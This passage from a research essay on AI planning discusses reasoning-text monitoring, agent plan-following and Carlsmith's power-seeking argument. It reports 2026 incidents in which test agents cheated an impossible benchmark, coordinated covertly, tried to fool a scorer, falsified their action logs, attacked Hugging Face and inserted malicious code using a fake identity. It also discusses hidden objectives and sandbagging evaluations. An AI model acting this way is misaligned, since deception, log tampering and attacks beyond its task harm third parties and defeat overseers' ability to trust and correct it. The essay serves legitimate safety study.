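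METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR proposes viewing reasoning text as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, instead of as a model's account of its own thinking. Its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it omits some of what influenced the models.

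Jia and Mu tested whether models depend more on their reasoning text when a task is hard. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, had solved. They changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. In one example, they changed a 3 in a calculation to a 7.

| Type of task | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the change | Noticed and corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
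|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because the split between ignored and corrected changes depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that classified the responses. The mathematics problems had different kinds of changes from the others, but that doesn't explain the difference in results. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, the model followed the change to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Wrong answers also tended to reuse words from the altered step, which suggests that the model was using that step's content.

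A model might follow a wrong step because it depends on the text, or because it is too weak at the task to detect the mistake. A small model trained for reasoning followed fewer of the altered steps. Jia and Mu think their results are a problem for monitoring, because the text has little effect in easy tasks, and mistakes in hard tasks spread before a monitor can intervene. The second concern seems less serious for an agent, because its scaffold can hold back each action until a monitor has read the plan.

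*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy factual questions, a probe could predict the final answer from the activations long before the text stated it. Stopping the model once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy, compared with up to 30% on difficult science questions. Much of the text on easy questions therefore came after the model had effectively settled on an answer. When a model changed direction in its text, the probe's prediction usually shifted sharply too, so these passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

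Sentences that state a plan may affect a model's final answer more than most other sentences do. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaced individual sentences with ones that had a different meaning and compared the final answers over 100 continuations. The most influential sentences were typically ones where the model planned or backtracked. This is fairly direct evidence that plans in reasoning text affect what comes next, although the answer may change in a way that doesn't follow from the new sentence.

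### Do agents follow the plans in front of them?

Carrying out a plan with tools is different from answering a question, and Liu and colleagues tested it by varying SWE-agent's four-phase plan. They compared the original plan with seven alternatives across 21,120 runs with four language models. The alternatives included no plan, a plan with one phase missing and a plan with the phases in a different order.

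The agents followed some of the steps in their written plans. When the plan included running the project's existing tests first, GPT-5 mini consistently did so. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from finding the code to editing it, but they tried to reproduce the bug more often when the original plan included that step. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates for all four models.

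Other actions seem to have come from training. Devstral-small, a model specialized in coding, went through much the same phases without a plan. When given a new plan that put editing the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often followed this new order, but that is weak evidence that the plan guided it, because it tended to skip reproducing the bug anyway. To test whether a plan has an effect, an investigator should therefore use one that calls for something the agent wouldn't otherwise do.

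People wrote these plans, whereas Oota and colleagues had models write their own and then gave each plan to the same model to carry out, one action at a time. They counted a plan as followed if the agent completed all the plan's checkable steps in order, even if it did other things in between. Agents followed 12% to 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the type of task. In a simulated household, Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

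A low score doesn't show that the text had no effect. An agent that finds a door locked at step two and sensibly changes the rest of its plan would count as not following it. Longer plans also give an agent more chances to deviate. If an agent kept to each step 90% of the time, it would complete 59% of five-step plans in order but only 35% of ten-step plans.

Oota and colleagues also built scaffolds that enforce the structure of a plan. These raised the success rate from 48% to 92% in the simulated household and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. In the household, the best scaffold had the model write several plans, carried out each one separately and kept the best result, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

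An agent can also follow a bad plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) finds little evidence that prompting methods or scaffolds make language models competent planners. The agents it tested changed their environment far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from attempting actions that weren't possible at that point. This is evidence about how well agents plan rather than whether they plan, since an agent can make a plan that fails.

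### Three relations between text and plan

A written plan can relate to an agent's actions in three ways. The text may itself be the plan, it may describe a plan the model has already formed in its activations, or it may be decoration that has no effect on the choice of action.

| Relation | If an investigator edits the text | What she would find in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| The text is the plan | The agent does what the new text describes | No settled plan before the model writes one |
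| The text reports an internal plan | The agent keeps to the original plan, or restores it | The same plan before the text appears; changing it changes both the text and the actions |
| The text is decoration | The agent's actions stay the same | A cause of the actions that doesn't match the text |

Editing the text can identify the first case, but it can't reliably distinguish the other two. If an agent ignores an edit, the investigator has to look for an internal plan and test whether it causes the actions, as researchers did when they suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the experiments described here did both for an agent's multi-step plan.

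One run can involve more than one of these relations. A model may form the first steps of a plan internally, write them down and work out the rest in text. If the scaffold later deletes the model's earlier reasoning and shows it only the plan, a text that began as a report becomes the agent's only record of what it had decided. The same text may so guide the agent in a long task but have no effect in a short one. This matters to anyone reconstructing an agent's intentions from its reasoning after an incident.

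### The model or the whole system

When a plan is stored as text, the planner may be the whole system rather than the language model alone. Suppose a scaffold restarts the model at every step and gives it only the goal, the stored plan and the latest result. No activations carry over and the weights stay the same, so only the text can carry the plan from one step to the next. The model might still ignore the text and work out the same plan from the goal each time. Editing the stored plan and checking whether the model's actions change would distinguish these possibilities.

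A system can also search over alternatives even if its model never compares two plans while writing one. In Oota and colleagues' household scaffold, for example, software collects several plans, and a judge chooses among their results. Similarly, Carlsmith's automated chief executive plans even though none of its parts has to plan.

An investigator who examined only the language model could therefore miss a plan that the system has. She could also find a plan in a file and wrongly conclude that the model would pursue the same goal in another scaffold. One way to check is to replace the model and leave the files unchanged. If the new model continues the plan, the stored text was enough to preserve it. Another is to delete the goal and the plan from the original model's files. If the model keeps pursuing the goal, at least part of what drives it is inside the model.

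## What investigators inferred from agent incidents in 2026

After an incident, investigators try to infer the agents' goals from the record of what the agents did and wrote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took action against real people and organizations, also without being asked.

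### A test that many agents couldn't pass

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning in the first case. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

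OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of these later attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

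On a solvable task, an agent that wants to follow the instructions may behave similarly to one that only wants a passing score. An impossible task distinguishes them, much as moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished two possible goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so thousands probably faced impossible tasks without joining the message board. METR studied only agents that used the board, and its findings may not apply to the others.

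Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As far as METR could tell, they could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

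An observer who assumed only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit the flag and stop. Their false belief about the scorer explains why they avoided using the flag. This is good evidence that their actions depended on the consequences they expected, because repeating whatever earned a score would not have led them to avoid it.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later judged that they seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining to identify their reasons, and an agent could have several.

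| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
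| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts barely help to decide between METR's explanation and Fortune's. When METR had GPT-5.6 Sol choose one main reason for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Even these categories overlap, because an agent might want to see other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

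The agents' earlier behavior gives METR's explanation some further support. Most of their messages before the attack were about ways to fool the scorer, and many agents were already confident that their own tasks had no solution. However, the 100 agents joined an attack that others had started. The search for a way into Hugging Face began two days earlier, when one agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The reasons hundreds of others joined in may not explain why that agent wanted the dataset.

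Some agents may not have had a definite plan. METR found that they often had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful to share. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, so a desire to pass their own test can't explain their behavior. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

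Part of the behavior may also have been habit. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on OpenAI's own investigation, the behavior behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. METR notes that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. An agent could have learned to look for other agents and join their projects without working out each time whether it would help. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training.

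Investigators could distinguish between some of these explanations by rerunning the test after giving the agents the scorer's code. Agents that were only trying to understand the scorer should then leave Hugging Face alone, while those looking for solutions should still try to get in. This would resemble Ward and colleagues' test of intention. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, even for its own researchers.

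### How reliable the record is

METR calls its answers preliminary and says it didn't have time to inspect the classifications of motive in detail. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had written a harmless description for a malicious code change, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it.

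The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, they made the record show a false result for a command, or a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small tests, apparently meant to prepare for fooling the scorer. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning text and found none. The reasoning text may still be incomplete, but the agents seem to have tampered with it less than with the record of their actions.

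The agents' reasoning text shows more about what they knew than about their main motive. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many similar remarks and no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which the proposing agent then dropped. These cases make it unlikely that the agents attacked Hugging Face simply because they misunderstood the limits of the task.

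### Plans shared between agents

Some of the planning is visible only when several transcripts are read together. The agent that started the message board was working on an impossible task when a newer agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the newer one, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. While the newer agent was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

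In one project, agents tried to learn about the scorer by leaving behind small programs that would report on it after their own runs ended. Early attempts set off false alarms. The coordinating agent later assigned other agents to continue the work and told them to recruit agents that had little budget left. On July 11, one of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used it to aim their own programs more precisely.

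This sequence is evidence that the messages guided the agents' actions, because the later agents used a detail from another agent's experiment. The transfer of notes is weaker evidence because the second agent had the same task and probably ran on the same model, so it might have formed a similar plan without the notes.

An agent in this project also compared options in writing. It estimated that one trick would help in less than 5% of cases but might carry a risk of more than 20%, and decided against it. It then deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting its work. Its action matched its reasoning, but nobody tested whether changing the estimates would have changed what it did.

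The group resembles Carlsmith's automated chief executive, in which several systems plan together, except that nobody designed the group to do so. An investigator who read only a recruited agent's transcript might see it take a risk that did not help with its own task. The investigator would understand why only after reading the messages of the agents that had asked for the experiment.

### What repeated runs add

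AISI's case includes a count of how often agents behaved this way, which a single transcript can't provide. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

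In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent created a false identity to vouch for the code. When another user objected, the agent claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake but replaced the code with a new malicious version. A developer on the project refused the change. The agent changed its method in response to an obstacle but kept pursuing the same result, as one would expect of a planner. AISI described the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

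These actions occurred in 10 runs, about 8% of the total. Five of the seven models took no such actions, so the overall rate may be a poor estimate for any particular model. The number of runs is more informative than the number of actions, since several actions in one run can be steps in the same attempt.

Some of the runs influenced one another. Help Net Security reports that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used what it had left. Agents in the Hugging Face attack influenced one another on a larger scale. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, but they were reading each other's messages, so their choices can't be counted as hundreds of independent decisions.

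iTnews also reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used the same technique to make their tools reachable from the internet. This suggests a stable tendency in the model, but a habit would also produce the same technique again and again. Runs in which agents reached the same result by different routes, after an experimenter had blocked the first one, would be better evidence of planning. AISI had designed its test to compare two simulated computer networks, so it didn't vary the conditions in this way.

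### Whether the agents believed their targets were real

An agent that attacks a real person may have believed that the person was part of the test. In one transcript that AISI published, Mythos 5 wrote that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI said it wasn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario.

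Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this question for AISI by recreating the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

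These experiments give better evidence than the original transcripts of whether the model's stated reason caused its behavior. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed its targets were simulated, it should have stopped in situations where it said they were real. However, a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise ignore, so its answer may not match what it assumed during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that the setting is simulated.

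Anthropic found a similar problem when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In three incidents, a model that had been told it had no internet access reached a real organization because of a faulty setup. Help Net Security describes how the three models responded:

- Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 realized that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and continued.
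- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic said it had still gone too far.

The newer model's decision seems to have depended on whether its target was real, while Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. There is only one incident for each model, so the difference could be due to the models' training, the details of each case or chance.

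### What evidence from inside the models could settle

METR based its conclusions about motive on messages and transcripts, not on measurements of the models' activations. Such measurements could help determine what Mythos 5 believed. Researchers could train a probe on cases where the model clearly treats a person as real or simulated, then apply it to the moments before an attack. If the probe indicated "real" while the model wrote "simulated", the written reason would look more like an excuse. To test whether the belief affected the model's behavior, researchers would have to change those activations and see whether the model stopped.

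It would be harder to tell whether an agent attacked Hugging Face for the scorer or for solutions. Most of the agents mentioned both, so a probe would probably find both in their activations. Researchers would need to suppress each one separately and see which change made the agent give up the attack. They would also need to run the model again on the original transcripts, some of which are incomplete. Only OpenAI could make that possible for the main model in the attack.

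## Which criterion arguments for AI risk need

The argument that advanced AI systems will seek power concerns what they will do and, in part, how they choose to do it, so the behavioral criterion alone may not be enough for it. Carlsmith expects a system to seek power because it will notice that power would help it achieve its objectives. Some steps of the argument depend more than others on this claim about how the system chooses.

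### Four steps to power-seeking

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. He thinks this could do a lot of harm without threatening humanity's future, because the system doesn't try to gain power or keep the power it has. It would be much more dangerous if four things were true:

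1. It has an objective, such as keeping the lights on in town A.
2. It can tell that more power, such as extra computers or freedom from its operators, would serve that objective.
3. It acts on this in situations unlike its training.
4. It persists when people try to correct it.

Behavior can often show that a system has an objective. The operators could simulate storms that damage different lines and see whether the system keeps finding ways to supply town A. They might still infer the wrong objective, as an observer of the CoinRun agent could have before researchers moved the coin. An investigator needs to look inside the system mainly when two possible objectives lead to the same behavior in every situation she can set up.

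It is harder to establish that a system has what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which includes being able to tell what power would do for it. A strategically aware system can work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses that knowledge when it plans. Asking the system questions tests whether it knows these things, but not whether it plans with that knowledge.

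Actions can be ambiguous too. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders scored only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to barricade themselves with blocks and to lock up the ramps before the seekers could use them. They acted as if they understood that the blocks and ramps were valuable. But training strengthened whatever the hiders did in games they won, so locking up the ramps could have been a habit. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning to ascribe to them. An experimenter could learn more by making the walls too high for any ramp and checking whether the hiders still locked up the ramps in the next game.

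This step requires a mechanism through which information about the consequences of power influences the system's choice. Otherwise, the system isn't seeking power for the reason the argument gives. The system doesn't have to compare many plans or contain an explicit objective.

Past behavior is weakest as evidence for the step about new situations, as Shah's objection to relying on the intentional stance made clear. According to Carlsmith, we should expect a system to seek power by default in a given situation if it would plan there in pursuit of a problematic objective, if seeking power there would promote that objective, and if its model of the world would let it recognize this. All three conditions concern the new situation, so someone who has watched the system only in other situations needs a reason to think they will hold. One such reason would be that the system predicts the results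 of its options when it acts, because it could then discover an option that training never rewarded. Another would be that its training covered very similar situations.

One clear case of resistance can show that a system is able to persist against correction. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a Mythos 5 agent replaced its malicious code with a new version after someone objected to it. A lack of resistance in tests shows much less, because the corrections may not have threatened anything the system was pursuing, or resisting may have been hopeless. Evidence about the mechanism helps an investigator estimate how far the resistance would go. A system that works out responses as it goes may keep resisting after one with a fixed set of responses would have run out. The system's time horizon also matters. Carlsmith suggests that a system with short-term objectives has less reason to gather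 resources and is more likely to give up power once it has finished with it.

### Is Carlsmith's standard consistent?

Carlsmith's "close enough" standard requires only similar predictions, yet he leaves open whether AlphaStar plans because he doesn't know how much it represents the long-term consequences of its actions. This looks inconsistent, because observers can see AlphaStar carry out complex strategies over long games of StarCraft. If only prediction mattered, observing those games should be enough to tell whether it plans.

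The two positions are compatible if facts about a system's internals are evidence about what it will do in other situations. Recorded games show how AlphaStar plays under the usual rules, but not what it would do if the designers doubled the cost of a unit it relies on. An observer can expect it to change its strategy fairly soon if it represents consequences, but if it follows learned patterns, it may keep trying to build an army it can't afford. On this reading, AlphaStar's representations matter because they help observers make such predictions, and Carlsmith can be unsure about them without adding a second requirement to his definition. This reading also fits his remark that GPT-3's outputs don't directly show whether it plans.

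Suppose someone could build a version of Block's lookup machine whose table listed the best power-seeking action for every possible situation. On this reading, it would count as a planner under Carlsmith's standard, since its behavior would match a planner's everywhere. Many philosophers would say that the machine doesn't really plan, but the classification is sensible because people would have just as much reason to fear the machine as a real planner.

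But this reading makes it much harder to show that a system is a planner. Calling a system a planner now implies predictions about every situation the risk argument covers, including those nobody can safely test. Carlsmith says he has tried to define his terms so that such predictions are valid. If so, the step from planning to power-seeking is fairly easy to justify, and most of the uncertainty is about whether future systems will be planners in this demanding sense.

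He warns that the predictions may not hold for weaker notions of planning, and that people could use a weak notion at one point in their reasoning and a strong one at another. For example, someone might say that a customer-service model plans because it handles refunds in a sensible order, and then conclude that it will try to avoid being replaced. Treating the model as a planner may be a very good way to predict how it handles refunds, but no help in predicting how it would respond to being replaced.

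### Planning one decision and improving later ones

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains comments from several reviewers on Carlsmith's report. In the discussion, one reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, pressed Carlsmith on what he meant by planning. Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without its tree search. With the search, AlphaGo simulates what different moves would lead to and uses the results to choose better moves. Garfinkel saw no sense in which it does this without the search, even if it plays as well as a person. He said that if both versions counted as planners, he no longer understood what the distinction was or why it mattered for safety.

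Garfinkel thought an important feature of planners is that they can improve their decisions without further learning. A chess player can reject the obvious move after thinking for another minute, but AlphaGo's network gives the same answer no matter how much time it has. He accepted that a network might do something like a search in a single pass through its layers. But planning tends to take many steps in sequence, and he thought eight layers were far too few to do a meaningful amount of it. Another participant replied that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would eventually do something like this.

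Carlsmith answered by separating two conceptions of planning, both of which involve the system running something like simulations. On his own conception, the system plans if those simulations help determine its output in the right way. He took Garfinkel to also require that the system's policy be different and better afterward. He suggested testing for this by giving the system an input, letting it simulate and respond, and then giving it the same input again. If it can do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time, it plans in the more demanding sense.

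Carlsmith's test for the demanding conception doesn't quite capture Garfinkel's idea. Suppose AlphaGo clears its search tree after every move and its weights stay fixed. More time will still improve each move, but the program won't play any better when the same position comes up again. It would fail the test, although AlphaGo is Garfinkel's own example of a system that plans. There are three separate abilities: letting simulations determine a choice, making better choices with more time, and keeping the improvement for later.

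| System | Simulations determine the choice | More time improves the choice | The improvement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with tree search, cleared after each move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leela's policy network alone | Probably, in difficult puzzles | No | No |
| Sokoban network (DRC) | Probably | Yes, up to a point | Within a level |
| Language-model agent that saves notes on what worked | Depends on the agent | Often | Yes, while the notes remain |

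The studies of Leela have since given Garfinkel's opponents some support, because a 15-layer network seems to use information about a move two turns ahead. The studies don't show that the network can search deeply in one forward pass.

Carlsmith agreed that the more demanding kind of planning is more dangerous. A system that improves its policy by thinking can change without new data, and its developers may not anticipate the result. He regarded this as one case of a broader risk from systems that keep learning after deployment. He had a separate worry that someone might greatly increase a system's ability by changing one setting, such as search depth. A system could have such a setting without its improvements lasting, or the reverse.

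For the power-seeking argument, he required only that a system run simulations that affect its choice. He imagined developers who build several planners that never seek power, then train one that runs more sophisticated simulations. On some input, the new system works out that seeking power or deceiving its developers would help, and acts on that. It doesn't have to improve its policy first. This seems right, and it means the argument can apply to a system with frozen weights. It also means a good record from earlier models is poor evidence about a new one that can predict further ahead.

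### An argument that leaves planning out

In a footnote, Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't refer to planning or objectives. It considers a system whose behavior promotes a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behavior to carry over to a new circumstance where seeking power would promote the same kind of outcome, then we should expect the system to seek power there.

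For example, a system might keep a warehouse stocked through strikes, price rises and supplier failures. Its managers might then decide to replace the system, although doing so would let stocks run low for a month. If the system's tendency to keep the warehouse stocked carries over to this case, it will interfere with the replacement. This argument does not require the system to foresee the shortage.

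This version is compatible with the behavioral criterion, but it depends heavily on the claim that the behavior will carry over to new circumstances. Carlsmith finds that plausible for a system whose training covered enough kinds of circumstances. He thinks the argument is weaker if the training also penalized any power-seeking the trainers could see. The warehouse system might have learned both to keep stocks up and to avoid interfering with its managers' decisions. Where those tendencies conflict, they can't both carry over, and past behavior alone doesn't show which one would.

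He also notes that a system might acquire a general ability to bring about an outcome by learning to plan, in which case planning would still explain the ability. He thinks the argument as a whole is strongest when it rests on the expectation that something like agentic planning will develop. The footnoted version is therefore useful mainly for systems whose internals nobody understands. Someone using it can worry about these systems without first proving that they plan, but needs good evidence from training about how their behavior generalizes.

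### Where the criteria disagree

A system can meet both criteria, either one alone, or neither. In the table, "planning inside" means that the system meets the mechanistic criterion, whether or not anyone has checked.

| | Planning inside | No planning inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Treating it as a planner predicts what people have seen** | Both criteria count it as a planner, as with AlphaZero | Only the behavioral criterion does, as with a large bundle of heuristics |
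| **Treating it as a planner doesn't predict what people have seen** | Only the mechanistic criterion does, as with a planner that has had no reason to show its objective | Neither does, as with a robot that twitches at random |

Amortized planning or evolution could produce a system that is a bundle of heuristics. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who let simulated agents evolve in a world where trees hid them from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. Selection had shaped their behavior only up to the age when it stopped affecting their offspring. An observer who had watched only young agents might have wrongly concluded that they sought trees in order to survive.

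The behavioral criterion leads people to expect too much of such a system. They may prepare for it to invent new ways around every safeguard, and lose useful work by restricting it. They may also overlook the ordinary failures that occur when the system applies a rule where it no longer helps. These mistakes can be serious, but people can usually discover and correct them.

The mechanistic criterion leads to the opposite mistake. Someone who finds no planning may conclude the system can't seek power, although training could have given it habits of acquiring resources, as in the hide-and-seek games. How dangerous such habits are depends on how many situations they work in. If taking over a company's network means getting past 40 different obstacles, and the system's learned responses have a 95% chance of working on each, it has about a 13% chance of getting past all of them. A planner that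 could work out a new response after a failure would probably do better.

That 13% chance of success is less reassuring if people run many copies. Twenty independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of at least one success. Copies with the same heuristics would tend to fail at the same obstacles, so the true figure should be lower, and defenders might notice the early failures. But if training had covered most of the obstacles, a developer would be making a serious mistake by dismissing the danger because the system only follows heuristics.

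A system might plan internally without revealing its objective, for several reasons. Its real objective may have required the same actions as its assigned one in every situation so far. It may be planning to behave well until people trust it with more power. Or gaining power may so far have taken more effort than it was worth. Carlsmith points out that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. Someone who had only seen them pass up starting a company could badly misjudge whether they would pick up the check.

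Behavioral evidence can mislead an observer about such a system in two ways. If the system does routine work while it waits, the observer may not realize that it plans. More often, she will probably see that it plans but assume that it is pursuing its assigned objective. The mistake could do great harm, because people might not discover it until the system had enough power to stop them from correcting it.

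The mechanistic criterion would classify this system as a planner, if anyone could apply it successfully, but it would also classify AlphaZero and a car's route-finding software as planners. Finding a search process doesn't reveal what the search is for. Even a planner with a bad objective may be fairly safe. Carlsmith describes a version of the grid controller that plans strategically for town A but never considers plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because training discouraged that kind of thinking. He doubts that this would be easy to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something it can recognize and that would serve its objective. Still, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with motives very unlike ours can follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Banning every system that plans internally would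 rule out many harmless ones.

### Catastrophe without an AI that plans

Some people think this dispute overlooks a more immediate danger, because a catastrophe may not require an AI that plans. An intelligence agency could have an AI system that is extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion but never sets itself a goal. The agency's staff would decide which governments to infiltrate, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and the system would carry out each task. The agency could then permanently disempower nearly everyone else. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale example of software carrying out a strategy devised by people. This kind of catastrophe could also come sooner, since the AI would need fewer abilities.

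Carlsmith could reply that he calls his argument one specific worry among several, and that it concerns systems people have lost control of. He also has a reason for singling out systems that seek power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't defend that power when people step in, so it is harder to see why people would fail to contain the damage before it became existential.

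This reply works well for accidents but is less convincing for deliberate misuse. The agency's staff would try to keep their power and would use the AI to resist anyone who tried to stop them. Carlsmith could add that the staff and the AI together form a system that plans, as his automated chief executive does. That preserves the link between planning and power-seeking, but it drops the assumption that the AI itself must do the planning.

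The remedies depend on whether people or the AI system do the planning. Governments can investigate people, restrict their access to powerful models and watch for the messages they need to send to coordinate. Human attention also limits how many systems one group can direct closely. None of this helps much against a system that directs itself. Examining a model's internals could correctly show that the agency's AI does no planning, yet reveal almost nothing about how dangerous it is. For misuse, measures of capability are more informative than either criterion for planning.

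### Behavioral thresholds for oversight

People who have to decide how closely to supervise an AI system can't wait for agreement about what planning is. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose that they measure how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. They argue that courts already infer intent from observable conduct, and that a measure of this kind doesn't require any view about consciousness or legal personhood. An evaluator would score the system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

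- **Purpose:** it acts toward a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates later consequences.
- **Volition:** it starts actions that nobody prompted.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end.

The overall score is the average of the five. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and the later levels begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Higher levels call for more supervision, such as human approval of important actions or limits on the tools the system can use.

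Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate this with an imaginary system that drafts contracts for a lawyer. It revises clauses without being asked, keeps its aims from one draft to the next and anticipates financial risks. It therefore scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. The lawyer might then have to approve key clauses, and the system might no longer be able to change some of them by itself. Without these limits, it could insert a harmful clause that no particular person had chosen, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

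The measure is practical because evaluators don't need access to a model's weights and can test the model together with its scaffold, which is what people use. It also makes sense if the system is only a bundle of heuristics, because a client who loses money through a bad clause doesn't care whether the system planned it. If the score is too high, the main consequence is that the lawyer does some unnecessary checking.

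The average hides some differences that matter for power-seeking. A system that keeps going without anticipating results (0 for foresight, 4 for everything else) scores 3.2, and so does one that anticipates results but waits for instructions (0 for volition, 4 for everything else). Chiappetta and Mahari therefore recommend using the separate scores to choose safeguards. Small disagreements between raters can also change a system's level. If one rater gave the contract system one point less on one dimension, its score would fall from 3.0 to 2.8 and it would drop to level 2.

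They say that nobody has validated the measure, that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved, and that the thresholds would have to vary with the setting. They also mention that a system might imitate intentional behavior during an evaluation without behaving that way reliably afterward, which would make its score too high. For the power-seeking argument, it would be worse if a system recognized the evaluation and appeared less capable of foresight or independent action than it is.

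They recommend that designers reduce a system's memory, planning depth or freedom to start new tasks if its score is too high for its use. This is straightforward when those abilities come from removable parts of the scaffold, but harder when a network has learned to plan during training, as the Sokoban network did.

### Internal evidence before calling a system safe

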